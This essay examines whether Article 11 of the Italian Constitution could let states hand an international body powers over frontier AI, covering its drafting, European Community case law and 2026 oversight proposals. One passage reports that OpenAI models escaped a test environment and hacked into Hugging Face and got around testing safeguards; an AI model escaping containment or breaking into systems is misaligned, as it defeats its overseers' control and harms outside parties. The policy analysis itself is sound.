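# Article 11 of the Italian Constitution as a Model for Giving an International Body Oversight of Frontier AI

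## What Article 11 says and how it came to be written

In Article 11 of its Constitution, Italy rejects war and accepts limits on its sovereignty for the sake of peace and justice among nations. The article has been in force since 1948, and Italy's membership of the European Union rests on it. Several current proposals would create an international agency to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the training runs that produce them. Such an agency would need powers that only states now have, such as the power to enter a data centre without the owner's consent or to refuse permission for a training run. Could a clause like Article 11 let states hand those powers over?

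The article is one sentence in three parts. In the official English text, Senato della Repubblica's *Constitution of the Italian Republic* (2023), Italy first rejects war as an instrument of aggression and as a means of settling international disputes. It then agrees, "on conditions of equality with other States", to limitations of sovereignty that are "necessary to ensure peace and justice among Nations". Last, it undertakes to promote and encourage international organisations with those goals. The second part, the sovereignty clause, matters most for an AI agency. A limitation of sovereignty here means a state's acceptance that an outside body may make decisions or carry out acts on the state's territory that otherwise only the state could.

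### The drafting, 1946–1947

Italians elected a Constituent Assembly in June 1946, after two decades of Fascism and a lost war. On 3 December a subcommittee took up a draft by Giuseppe Dossetti, a Christian Democrat and young professor of canon law. The constitutional lawyer Carlassare (2013) reconstructs the debate from the Assembly's records in *L'art. 11 Cost. nella visione dei Costituenti*. In the draft's first paragraph, the State renounced wars of conquest. In the second, it consented, "on conditions of reciprocity", to the limits on sovereignty that "the organisation and defence of peace" required. Camillo Corsanego, also a Christian Democrat, strongly supported the idea. He said that almost all the recent ruin came from the arrogance with which each state had insisted on absolute sovereignty, and that nations should now recognise a higher authority to settle their disputes. The Communist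 leader Palmiro Togliatti expected the movement to outlaw war to produce new forms of sovereignty.

Mario Cevolotto, of the small Labour Democratic party, thought international cooperation changed too fast for a constitution to "crystallise" it, according to *Pace e guerra nel dibattito alla Costituente* (Chieffi, 2023). He also saw that the draft amounted to recognising the superior authority of the United Nations, then a year old. *El artículo 11 de la Constitución como fundamento de la integración europea* (Citino, 2023) reports his warning that nothing would justify this if the new organisation failed. Dossetti answered that the words on reciprocity would give Italy something close to an alibi in its talks with other nations, because it could refuse any limit that the others did not accept too. Cevolotto dropped his objection, remarking that Italy would then give up part of its sovereignty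 only once countries such as the Soviet Union had done the same. The subcommittee merged the two paragraphs into one and approved the text unanimously.

The equality condition began as protection for a weak state. Italy was negotiating a peace treaty as a defeated country, and its delegates expected the victors to impose terms. Some deputies thought the whole article absurd for that reason. Francesco Saverio Nitti, a former prime minister, said foreigners would laugh at a country solemnly giving up conquest while others effectively controlled it.

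By 24 January 1947, when the full drafting commission of 75 members debated the article, the condition had become "reciprocity and equality", and the limits had to be necessary to an international organisation that would secure peace and justice for peoples. Emilio Lussu, a federalist from Sardinia, proposed writing "European and international organisation" to keep open the chance of a federal Europe, whether soon or in the distant future. Aldo Moro, later prime minister, agreed with the substance but replied that "international" already covered every case, including Lussu's. The commission accepted Lussu's idea but did not add the word "European". Citino describes the amendment as withdrawn, Carlassare as not approved.

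The doubts about the United Nations came back in the full Assembly in March. Gino Pieri, a Socialist and European federalist, objected to the Security Council, where five states had, in his words, taken on the guardianship of all the other peoples of the world. He expected such a body to prevent wars between minor nations at best. He said it had already failed to deal with the tension between Iran and Russia or with the British troops in Greece. The independent deputy Ugo Damiani took the other side. He admitted that no organisation able to guarantee peace was yet in sight, but thought that one had to come, because science had produced terrible weapons against which there was no defence, and a world without a common government would destroy itself. Violini (2018), in *Passato e presente in dialogo sul futuro dell'Europa*, quotes him calling the article the "potential fact" of a new history.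 Damiani spoke only for himself, but his speech shows that at least one drafter read the clause as an answer to a technology that no state could guard against alone.

On 24 March Celeste Bastianetto, a Christian Democrat, tried again to add a mention of Europe to the article. His amendment would have had Italy accept the limits on sovereignty necessary "to the unity of Europe" as well as to an order of peace and justice. Meuccio Ruini, who chaired the commission, called European unity a thoroughly Italian aspiration but asked the Assembly not to stop at Europe's borders, since other continents, including America, wished to take part in international organisation. He added that the broader wording did not rule out closer ties within Europe. Bastianetto withdrew the amendment.

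That exchange is the best evidence for treating the clause as a template. The drafters had in mind both the United Nations, which Italy joined only in December 1955, and a European federation, which did not exist. They chose words wide enough to cover both and named neither. The jurist Piero Calamandrei had recommended something similar in a September 1945 newspaper article, which Chieffi cites. Builders leave stones jutting out of a wall so that a later wing can be joined to it, and Calamandrei wanted the Constitution to have legal stones like these, ready for a federation "not yet born".

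Two more changes produced the final text. Reciprocity was dropped, while *parità*, equality of position, remained. The committee that polished the wording also added the promise to promote organisations for peace, taking up an amendment by the Socialist Mario Zagari. He wanted the article to show that Italy wanted such bodies to exist and did not merely consent to them.

### Four tests, and the words left open

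In Carlassare's reading, an organisation that seeks powers through Article 11 must aim at peace and justice among nations, and Italy must stand on an equal footing with its other members. The wording also requires that there be a limitation of sovereignty and that the limitation be necessary.

Many international bodies do not need permission from Article 11 because they do not limit the state's sovereignty. An agency that only published safety research or recommended voluntary standards would be one of them. Citino notes that the Constitutional Court refused to base the European Convention on Human Rights on Article 11 because the Convention did not in itself require limitations of sovereignty. della Cananea (2023), in *The Italian Legal Order and the European Union*, argues that the article's clause on limiting sovereignty breaks with the idea, inherited from Bodin and Hobbes, that sovereignty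 is indivisible. On this view, sovereignty is a set of separate powers, and Italy can transfer the exercise of one and keep the rest. It therefore makes sense to examine an AI agency's powers one at a time, considering inspection separately from licensing.

The purpose test is strict. *Constitutional Justice and Peace* (Nevola and Diaco, 2022), a paper from the Constitutional Court's own research department, treats peace in Article 11 as a concept of international law about relations between states. Other articles cover order and safety inside Italy. A treaty to protect Italian consumers from faulty chatbots would therefore fit badly, while a treaty to keep states from racing each other towards dangerous AI systems would fit much better. Carlassare cites the Constitutional Court for the point that a treaty which limits sovereignty must match the aims in Article 11, whatever other ends it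 serves. However, the drafters understood peace as more than the absence of war. Dossetti explained that he had written "organisation" of peace to include cooperation between nations for the common good, and Chieffi finds in the debates a positive idea of peace that extends to reducing the economic and social inequalities that breed conflict. An AI treaty would qualify more easily under that wider idea, but so would almost any other treaty.

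The English translation of the necessity requirement omits an important noun. In Italian, the limits must be necessary to an *ordinamento*, a legal order, that ensures peace and justice. Nevola and Diaco keep the noun in their paraphrase, as "world order". On this reading, a government would have to show that the order serves peace and could not work without the power in question, but not that a single inspection or licence would prevent a war. That is easier to argue, though critics could still object that a milder power would be enough.

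Equality has proved the most flexible of the four. The drafters gave up the word "reciprocity", which compares what each state surrenders. Equality of position compares the states' standing under the arrangement, which can be equal even if a rule weighs more heavily on one of them. The Constitutional Court still uses the older word, but more loosely. In judgment 300 of 1984, which Chieffi quotes, the Court held that the drafters had not meant to demand identical limits from every party, and that unequal treatment is allowed if the need to promote peace and justice justifies it. The equality test therefore depends on the purpose test, and a state that came off worse under a treaty could no longer rely on the simple alibi that Dossetti had promised Cevolotto.

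The drafters left the key terms undefined. They did not say what counts as justice among nations, how much sovereignty a state can give up before a limitation becomes a surrender, whether equality concerns votes, duties or burdens, or who judges whether a limitation is necessary. In practice Parliament judges necessity first, when it votes on a treaty, and the Constitutional Court may do so afterwards. The constitutional historian Sergio Bartole, whom Violini cites, observed that the clause identifies the permitted instruments of foreign policy only by their aim. It lists no powers or organisations and requires no special majority. Because the clause is so vague, Ruini could leave Europe out of the text without excluding it, and a government could also bring an AI agency under it. But the text alone will settle few disputes about such an agency.

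### How a treaty enters Italian law

International rules enter Italian law in more than one way. Article 10 requires the legal system to conform to the generally recognised principles of international law, meaning custom. Tomaso Perassi, the international lawyer who proposed this rule in the Assembly, described it as a device of automatic adaptation, by which Italian law changes whenever custom does, without Parliament having to act. No custom obliges states to open their AI laboratories to foreign inspectors, so an international oversight agency would need a treaty.

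Article 80 requires Parliament to authorise ratification by law where a treaty is political in nature, provides for arbitration or judicial settlement, changes Italy's territory, imposes costs or alters existing laws. An inspection treaty would almost certainly fall into several of these classes. Parliament must also give the treaty effect inside Italy, and it normally does so in the same statute, known as the execution law. Since a 2001 reform, Article 117 has required the national and regional legislatures to respect Italy's international obligations, so the Constitutional Court can strike down a later statute that breaches a treaty in force. The Court can also strike down part of an execution law if the treaty it implements violates the Constitution.

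The question is whether Parliament must pass an ordinary law or a constitutional one. An ordinary law needs a simple majority in both chambers. A constitutional law must follow Article 138, which Nevola and Diaco reproduce. Each chamber votes twice, at least three months apart, and the second vote needs an absolute majority of members. Within three months of publication, one fifth of the members of either chamber, 500,000 voters or five regional councils may demand a referendum, unless both chambers passed the law by a two-thirds majority on the second vote.

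A treaty that moves public powers to an outside body alters the division of powers laid down in the Constitution, which ordinary laws normally cannot do. Citino relates that when the first European treaties came before Parliament, some lawyers concluded that a constitutional law was needed. Others replied that Article 11 had already given the constitutional permission, so an ordinary law was enough. Parliament adopted the second view, and the Constitutional Court later confirmed it. For a state thinking of copying the clause, the main practical effect is that the country has the hard constitutional argument once, in advance, and each later treaty needs only an ordinary majority.

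No outside rule admitted through Article 11 may override the supreme principles of the constitutional order or the inviolable rights of the person. Italian lawyers call these principles and rights the counter-limits. No official list of them exists, as della Cananea points out, so the Court identifies them case by case.

### Permission or duty

Italian lawyers have long disagreed about whether Article 11 only allows Italy to join organisations for peace or also obliges it to. The disagreement grew out of a broader one about which constitutional provisions were legally binding. In February 1948 Italy's highest ordinary court held that some were merely programmatic, meaning that they set goals for the legislature and bound nobody until it acted. According to Citino, prominent scholars then applied this argument to Article 11. They accepted the rejection of war as law but played down the parts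 that seemed to place a positive but indefinite duty on the state. Citino says that in the early years of European integration the article worked mainly as a "permissive" or "procedural" rule that let European law into the Italian legal system.

Carlassare rejects that division of the article. She argues that the drafters wrote a single sentence because they thought a state could not seriously give up war while keeping absolute sovereignty. If peace and justice rank above sovereignty, Italy cannot refuse the limits they require, so long as the organisation truly serves those ends. Azzariti (2022), in *Costituzione rimossa*, likewise insists that the Constitution must direct how the government behaves towards other states and inside the organisations Italy belongs to. Violini reports an intermediate position, held by some scholars, that the promise to promote such organisations binds Italy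 politically and morally but not legally.

The wording of Article 11 suggests that Italy may accept limits on its sovereignty and has some duty to support international organisations. Italy "agrees" to the limits, which implies permission, but it "promotes and encourages" the organisations, and Zagari proposed his amendment because he thought consent alone was too passive. A government could hardly keep that promise while working to wreck every international body for peace. A duty to accept a particular treaty is much harder to find, because somebody has to judge whether the treaty's limits are necessary and its terms equal, and the Constitution leaves that judgement first to Parliament. There is also no obvious way to enforce such a duty. The Constitutional Court reviews laws, settles conflicts between public powers, tries charges against the President and rules on whether referendums may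 go ahead, but none of these powers lets it order Parliament to ratify a treaty. Under Article 11, Italy could therefore join an AI agency that passed the four tests, and its government would have a constitutional reason to help build one, but Parliament would remain free to vote no.

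## Proposals for an international AI agency and the powers it would hold

Current proposals for an international AI agency mention five powers. From weakest to strongest, they are setting standards, receiving reports, inspecting sites and models, licensing training runs or releases, and shutting down training runs. Italy would need the permission in Article 11 for only some of these powers.

### Where a limitation of sovereignty begins

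An international agency could set standards for frontier AI, such as how developers should test a model or protect it from theft. A state gives up no sovereignty if its government can decide whether to adopt each standard. It does give some up if a majority of members can adopt binding standards, because an outvoted state must then apply a rule it rejected. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that Anne Bouverot, who headed France's AI summit, called for a World AI Organisation to define binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. Whether such a body would limit its members' sovereignty depends on its voting rule.

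Under a reporting duty, developers tell their government about planned training runs or serious incidents, and the government passes the information to the agency. The state takes on an obligation, as in any treaty, but its own officials still collect the information under its own law. A treaty that required only reporting would probably fall outside Article 11, as the European Convention on Human Rights does.

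Inspection limits Italian sovereignty when it is compulsory, but not when the agency visits by invitation. When agency staff enter a data centre in Lombardy, read the operator's records or test a model against the owner's wishes, they exercise a power that otherwise only the Italian authorities hold. Remote monitoring, in which the agency receives data about how the operator uses its chips, has much the same effect if the operator may not refuse it.

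Licensing also takes a decision away from the state, because the agency rather than an Italian regulator decides whether a training run may start or a model may go on sale. An order to stop is harsher still, since it applies to a run on which a company has already spent heavily or a model that people already use. An agency could address either decision directly to the firm, which would make the agency a supranational body, or to the state, which would then have to act against the firm under national law. In the second case, the state would keep control of its police and courts but would still not make the decision itself.

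### What twenty governments asked for

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers. As leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly that September, a group of them published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), dated 21 September. They noted that capable systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

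The last request is for UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" a body "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The body would therefore call a meeting based on what a model can do, not how much computation went into it, and the states would decide what happens next. The proposal does not mention licences or stop orders.

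How much sovereignty the signatories meant to give up depends on what they meant by "enable verification". An agency could enable verification by sending in its own inspectors, which would require states to limit their sovereignty, or by supplying test methods to national institutes, which would not. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) paraphrases the passage as calling for a body that would "verify compliance", but the leaders chose vaguer wording, probably so that more of them could sign. They also left membership, voting and penalties open.

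The signatories were leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen as President of the European Commission, for a total of 22 names. Stanciuc, writing a day later about the version on the Dutch government's website, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker his own global AI agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency.

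### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI has proposed international oversight several times in 2026, but the powers it would grant have been more modest than its aims. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested a body led by the United States with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), Lehane said it could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear plants. It could be built by connecting the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models, with other countries' AI safety institutes.

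On 8 June, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, went further in *Built for broad benefit*. They wrote that an international organisation should help coordinate the leading AI projects to reduce catastrophic risk, because companies and countries find it hard to escape the pressure to compete. They said one of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not say whether the organisation could order a slowdown or only host talks where governments agreed on one.

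Altman supplied some detail in a *Financial Times* article at the start of July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that government representatives and independent experts would meet in a US-led forum, agree on standards, and publish impartial analysis of models' capabilities and risks. The forum would also make the technology available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules". This is the closest OpenAI's plans come to a sanction, since a country that broke the rules could presumably lose access to the best models. Altman described the forum as a governance mechanism over the labs, but the penalty might well affect a country without a frontier developer more than it would a lab.

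In September OpenAI published two further texts. In the first, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on the 9th, Lehane (2026) asked for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. The second, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on the 21st, deals largely with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that increasingly take over the work of developing their successors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, the standards would cover how much of a company's research AI already does on its own, which automated research should trigger immediate human review, and how to classify and report incidents on a common severity scale. OpenAI said that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government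 would decide whether to write them into its law.

Italy could join such an arrangement without invoking Article 11. The June and September texts are compatible if one assumes that governments would use shared measurements to slow development through their own laws. But any government could refuse, which would leave the competitive pressure that Altman and Pachocki described in June in place. OpenAI would be one of the supervised companies, and light international standards suit it, though Lehane also asked Congress for mandatory national rules with independent assessment of the most capable models.

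The leading companies are also considering a private arrangement. In mid-September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Its model is the American self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokers and investment firms. Such a body would not need a treaty, but it would have no power over companies that chose not to join.

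### An agency on the nuclear model

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote the fullest design for an International AI Agency in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025. As the IAEA does for nuclear energy, the agency would set safeguard standards, monitor and inspect, and promote research and access to the technology. It would aim to make frontier development safe and secure without preventing it. Sharing the technology's benefits might also help such an agency qualify under Article 11, which refers to justice among nations as well as peace.

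The trigger is a compute threshold. Governments already apply extra scrutiny to models trained with more than about 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. That is roughly five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Belfield accepts that a rule based on dangerous capabilities would be more direct. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a regulator that waits for evidence of a dangerous capability may act too late.

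Belfield expects the agency to grow in five phases. National AI safety institutes first evaluate new models, then begin to share data and test models jointly. Governments agree on common safeguards at the international AI summits, which China has attended. The fourth phase introduces monitoring, at first only by checking whether companies have published the safety policies they promised, and later by trials of remote checks on their chips. Auditors visit data centres only in the fifth phase, to look for tampering with the chips. A state that followed this path could put off the constitutional question for years, until remote checks became compulsory or on-site inspections began.

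Licensing would stay with national regulators. A government might eventually require its own approval before a large training run, and the agency would harmonise these national systems and check that no state was undercutting the others. Belfield compares the plan with an earlier one by Trager and colleagues (2023), whose International AI Organisation would certify whole jurisdictions. Its staff would mostly examine whether a national regulator, such as Italy's, was doing its job, while Belfield's agency would monitor firms and facilities directly. The International AI Organisation would be much easier to reconcile with national sovereignty, but it would depend more on what each government chose to show it.

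A second treaty, which Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement, would provide the sanction. States could not import the most advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their system of regulation. No government would have to admit inspectors, but one that refused would soon lack the hardware for frontier AI. The penalty would fall on countries that import chips, including Italy, and would barely affect those that control the supply. This fits poorly with Article 11's requirement of conditions of equality, though Italy would be in the same position as most other members.

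### Licences and bans

Few proposals would give an international body the power to license AI systems. One comes from PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a global halt to the training of more powerful systems. It asks for a treaty signed by every UN member state and an agency similar to the IAEA that would grant approvals. Others would leave licensing to governments. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), speaking as head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, called on every country to license systems before development and again before release. Aguirre also wanted countries to bar companies that could not meet basic safety requirements from their markets, and to halt work on recursive self-improvement.

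The strictest published draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is an American research group that regards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a threat to human survival. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research, while people could keep using today's safe applications. The treaty has fifteen articles, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Article I forbids the parties to develop or deploy superintelligence or to let anyone under their jurisdiction work towards it. Article II sets the compute thresholds, which the drafters describe as guesses.

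The drafters chose to restrict research as well as computation because better algorithms and data would otherwise keep improving AI on permitted hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper that builds on the draft, adds that some research would undermine inspections, such as work on training a model across many scattered computers, which would be harder to find than one large data centre. The paper says that under the draft, representatives of "certain signatory countries" would staff the technical body that checks compliance.

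The ban itself would not be much of a constitutional novelty for Italy, because a state that promises to forbid something in its own law takes on a treaty obligation, even if a heavy one, without letting an outside body decide for it. The checking would limit Italy's sovereignty, and it might not meet Article 11's condition of equality with other states, since two states would lead the coalition and only some members would supply inspectors. Gino Pieri disliked a similar arrangement in the Security Council in 1947. Article I of the treaty also requires parties to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against development in countries outside the treaty. If those measures ever included force, Italy would have to reconcile them with Article 11's rejection of war.

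Scher, Abecassis and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their draft soon. In the conference version (2026), they judge that it would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but say that the political will does not exist.

### The United States, China and the sceptics

President Donald Trump rejected international oversight of AI at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, a day after the joint call. *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) quotes him as refusing any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. He said that he would not hold back something "bigger than the industrial revolution", and that the United States would monitor AI through its own Department of Justice and continue to lead the world in it. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that he compared people who warn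 that AI could kill everyone to those who had warned about global warming. Earlier that month, he had called the existential threat a "hoax".

Trump objected that the danger is not real, in which case no limit on sovereignty could be necessary, and that the United States would lose its lead under international control. A better voting rule or a more discreet inspection procedure would address neither objection. American refusal also weakens every other proposal, because many leading developers are American and Belfield's chip sanction builds on existing export controls, in which the United States plays the largest part.

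Other speakers at the UN asked for more oversight, but mostly in weaker forms. Secretary-General António Guterres said the countries leading in AI must share information about new safety risks, and proposed a multilateral framework for managing them. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil wanted regulation of AI and the large technology companies. On 23 September, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council at a session that France organised. According to the Future of Life Institute, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Amodei had gone further in an essay on 12 September, asking companies to slow down and to give independent evaluators complete access to their labs.

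China did not sign the joint call either. It has backed a different institution since July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation at a conference in Shanghai. Li presented it as a way to coordinate national rules and keep a few countries and companies from monopolising AI, which makes it closer to a standard-setting body than an inspectorate. The United States and China have meanwhile tried to deal with each other directly. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, mentions tentative American outreach to China, including a possible hotline. A hotline would not require either government to give up any authority, and it would not give other countries a say.

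Some people doubt that any agency could do the job, even if governments wanted one. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because verification was "practically impossible" (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). He argued that developers keep their most advanced work secret, and that the technology has huge numbers of users, serves both civilian and military ends, spreads fast and can be built into many other systems.

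Belfield had answered part of this in advance. Although a finished model may be intangible, training one requires physical infrastructure. If trends continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce, and only five to ten companies would matter. Inspectors would still need a technical way to check such a run, but they would know where to go. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers found ways to train frontier models with less computation or across scattered sites.

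Kozyulin and Belfield discuss different stages of a model's life. An agency could plausibly police the making of new frontier models while this still requires enormous data centres, but it could do little about copies already in circulation. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones that anybody can download, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. An agency would therefore have to act before or during training, when its powers would intrude most on the state and company involved.

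### Italy's position

Italy was not among the call's first signatories, although the list remained open to leaders of other countries. The statement was not binding, and von der Leyen's signature did not commit the Italian government. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had nevertheless asked for global rules before most of the autumn's speeches. According to Euronews' *Dibattito sui limiti dell'AI* (2026), she proposed global standards at the G7 summit in Evian in June to protect work, privacy and "human sovereignty", under the heading of a "technological humanism".

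The sovereignty in that phrase belongs to people, not states, and standards are the weakest of the five powers. Meloni's reasons also do not yet justify a stronger body, because each country can largely protect jobs and privacy by itself. An Italian government that wanted inspectors would do better to argue from the race between states.

Belfield lists Italy among the countries that agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to form an international network of AI safety institutes. Both Belfield and OpenAI treat this network as the starting point for a future international body. Yet OpenAI's September proposal named Kenya, India and Singapore among the countries with institutes, but not Italy.

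## The European Communities: powers transferred by ordinary law

The Italian Parliament used an ordinary law to give the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community powers over Italian companies similar to those an AI agency with inspectors would need. The High Authority began work in 1952, when the Community's members were Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Under Article 47 of the Community's treaty, it could obtain the information it needed directly from coal and steel firms and have it checked. If a firm evaded its duties under the article or knowingly gave false information, the High Authority could fine it up to 1% of its annual turnover and add a penalty for each day of delay.

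### The vote of 1952

Lupo (2023) reconstructs the debate on ratification in *La "supercláusula europea" del artículo 11 de la Constitución italiana*. Stefano Jacini, the Christian Democrat who presented the bill to the Senate, relied on Article 11 and said the treaty fully met its condition of equality. The opposition denied this and argued that only a constitutional law could limit sovereignty in this way. Prime Minister Alcide De Gasperi replied that the treaty implemented the Constitution and did not depart from it. He said Article 11 was enough as long as the member states kept most of their sovereignty, but a European federal state would need a new constitutional rule.

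In the Chamber of Deputies, Gaspare Ambrosini defended the same position, and the majority voted down an objection by the Communist Guido Martuscelli. The bill became law on 25 June 1952. Twelve years later, with Ambrosini as its president, the Constitutional Court confirmed that an ordinary law had been enough.

The government also had a practical reason for its reading of Article 11. Parliament had not yet passed the statute needed to hold referendums, and on the usual view a constitutional law therefore required a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The Communists and Socialists saw the Communities as the economic side of the Atlantic alliance, so the Communists opposed them and the Socialists had strong doubts. Lupo accepts that a constitutional law would have been more appropriate in the abstract, but says there were not enough votes to pass one.

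In 1957 Parliament used the same method for the European Economic Community (EEC) and for Euratom, its nuclear counterpart. The Communists voted against the EEC treaty. Della Cananea (2023), in *Italy and the European Union*, says the Socialists also voted against it, while Mangione (2022), in *The European Dimension to the Constitution of the Republic of Italy*, says they abstained.

### Costa v ENEL: could Parliament take the powers back?

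In December 1962 Italy nationalised its electricity industry and transferred the larger private companies to a state body, ENEL. Flaminio Costa, a lawyer and shareholder in one of them, Edisonvolta, refused to pay ENEL a bill of 1,925 lire. He told a small-claims judge in Milan that the nationalisation law was unconstitutional, partly because it breached the EEC treaty and so, indirectly, Article 11. The judge referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

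The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 14/1964* accepted that an ordinary law could execute the treaty, but held that Article 11 gives that law no more force than any other ordinary law. A later statute therefore prevails over it. If Parliament broke the treaty, Italy would be responsible to the other member states, but Italian judges would still have to apply the new statute. The Court saw no need to decide whether the nationalisation had breached the treaty, or to refer the case to the European Court of Justice.

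A Milan judge had also referred the dispute to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which answered on 15 July. In *Flaminio Costa v ENEL* (1964), the court held that the member states had permanently limited their sovereign rights by transferring powers to the Community, so no later national law could override Community law. Mańko (2024), in *Costa v Enel judgment*, places this doctrine, known as primacy, in the most fundamental constitutional core of the EU legal order.

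Both courts accepted that Italy had validly limited its sovereignty, but they disagreed about whether Parliament could undo the limit by passing an inconsistent statute. The answer would matter a great deal to an AI agency with licensing power. Under the Italian ruling of 1964, Parliament could have authorised a training run that the agency had refused, and no Italian judge could have stopped it for breaching the treaty.

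### A steelmaker against the High Authority

The Constitutional Court dealt with the coal and steel powers themselves in 1965. The High Authority had ordered Acciaierie San Michele, a Turin steelmaker, to pay a sum, and the company was resisting enforcement. The sum was probably a fine for not cooperating with the Authority's checks, since the Turin court cited Article 47.

San Michele denied that Italy had joined on equal terms. According to the Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 98/1965* (1965), the company complained that the treaty protected the largest coal and steel producers from being outvoted on important decisions, and that a qualified majority of states could change the High Authority's powers. It also argued that the Community did not serve peace among nations, because only some European states belonged and others had faced vetoes. The Constitutional Court did not rule on these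 serious arguments. The Turin judges had assumed that the treaty fitted Article 11 and had asked only whether firms had enough protection in court.

The Italian Constitution forbids special courts and guarantees judicial protection against the public administration. The Constitutional Court held that these rules applied only to Italian institutions, but added that access to a court is an inviolable right that Community bodies also had to respect. The Luxembourg court met that requirement because its judges were independent and could fully review an order to pay. Italian judges could check that officials enforced the order correctly, but only the Luxembourg court could suspend it. An AI agency that fined companies or stopped their training runs would need a comparably independent court to review its decisions.

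### Frontini: peace and equality

San Michele's objections arose again in another form eight years later, in cases where Franco Frontini and several companies were disputing levies on agricultural imports. EEC regulations had set the levies and bound people directly, without an Italian statute. Judges in Turin and Genoa asked whether the 1957 execution law could validly create a lawmaker outside Parliament. Italians could not repeal an EEC regulation by referendum or challenge it before the Constitutional Court, and Article 23 of the Constitution allows the state to impose payments only on the basis of a law. The Genoa judges also doubted that a clause about peace could cover an organisation whose aims were typically economic.

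The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 183/1973* (1973), known as Frontini, rejected all these objections. On the question of purpose, the Court said that the drafters of Article 11 had been thinking of the United Nations but had written principles of general value, which the European organisations put into practice. It relied mainly on the preamble to the EEC treaty, in which the six governments declared that they wanted an ever closer union of the European peoples and would strengthen the defences of peace and liberty. The Court concluded that the treaty matched the aims of Article 11 beyond any possible doubt.

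This test was easy to meet, because the Court looked at the declared aims and design of the whole organisation and did not ask whether a levy on imported food would help prevent war. The Community's lawyers had made a better argument in the San Michele case. They cited the May 1950 declaration by the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, which proposed putting French and German coal and steel production under a common authority to end the long conflict between the two countries. On this account, economic control was the means of keeping the peace. Supporters of an AI treaty could make the same case for joint control of computing power, and they would be wise to state the treaty's peaceful aim in its preamble.

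The Court also read equality generously. It regarded the powers Italy gained through membership as the counterpart of the limits on its sovereignty. Italy could appoint representatives to the Community's Assembly and Council and take part in forming the Commission and the Court of Justice. The Court also noted that other European states could join. It did not compare the number of votes each state had in the Council, so San Michele's complaint about the large producers would probably have failed. On this reasoning, an AI agency could give some members more votes than others, but Italy would need a real part in running it.

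The judges who referred the case had also raised the old objection to transferring powers by ordinary law. The Court agreed with the government's lawyers that Article 11 would add nothing if every limit on sovereignty still needed the Article 138 procedure, because Parliament could already use that procedure to change the Constitution.

### Granital: the ordinary judge sets the statute aside

The Court had also said in Frontini that national measures could not delay, change or repeal EEC regulations. This was very different from its position in 1964, but the Court did not say what a judge should do if Parliament passed a conflicting statute. Della Cananea explains that the judge had to refer each conflict to the Constitutional Court and wait for permission to apply Community law. In Simmenthal (1978), the Court of Justice rejected this arrangement and told national judges to set conflicting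 national law aside at once.

The Constitutional Court gave way in 1984, in a case about barley. Granital, an Italian company, had imported 500 tonnes of barley from Canada through the port of Savona in 1972. Customs accepted the company's import declaration, then charged a reduced levy that had come into force after the acceptance. In 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled that the correct rate was the one in force on the day of acceptance, and customs demanded another 364,000 lire. An Italian decree of 1978 adopted the same rule, but only from September 1976, which seemed to entitle Granital to the lower rate. The Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 170/1984* (1984) records that a court in Genoa asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decree's starting date for that reason.

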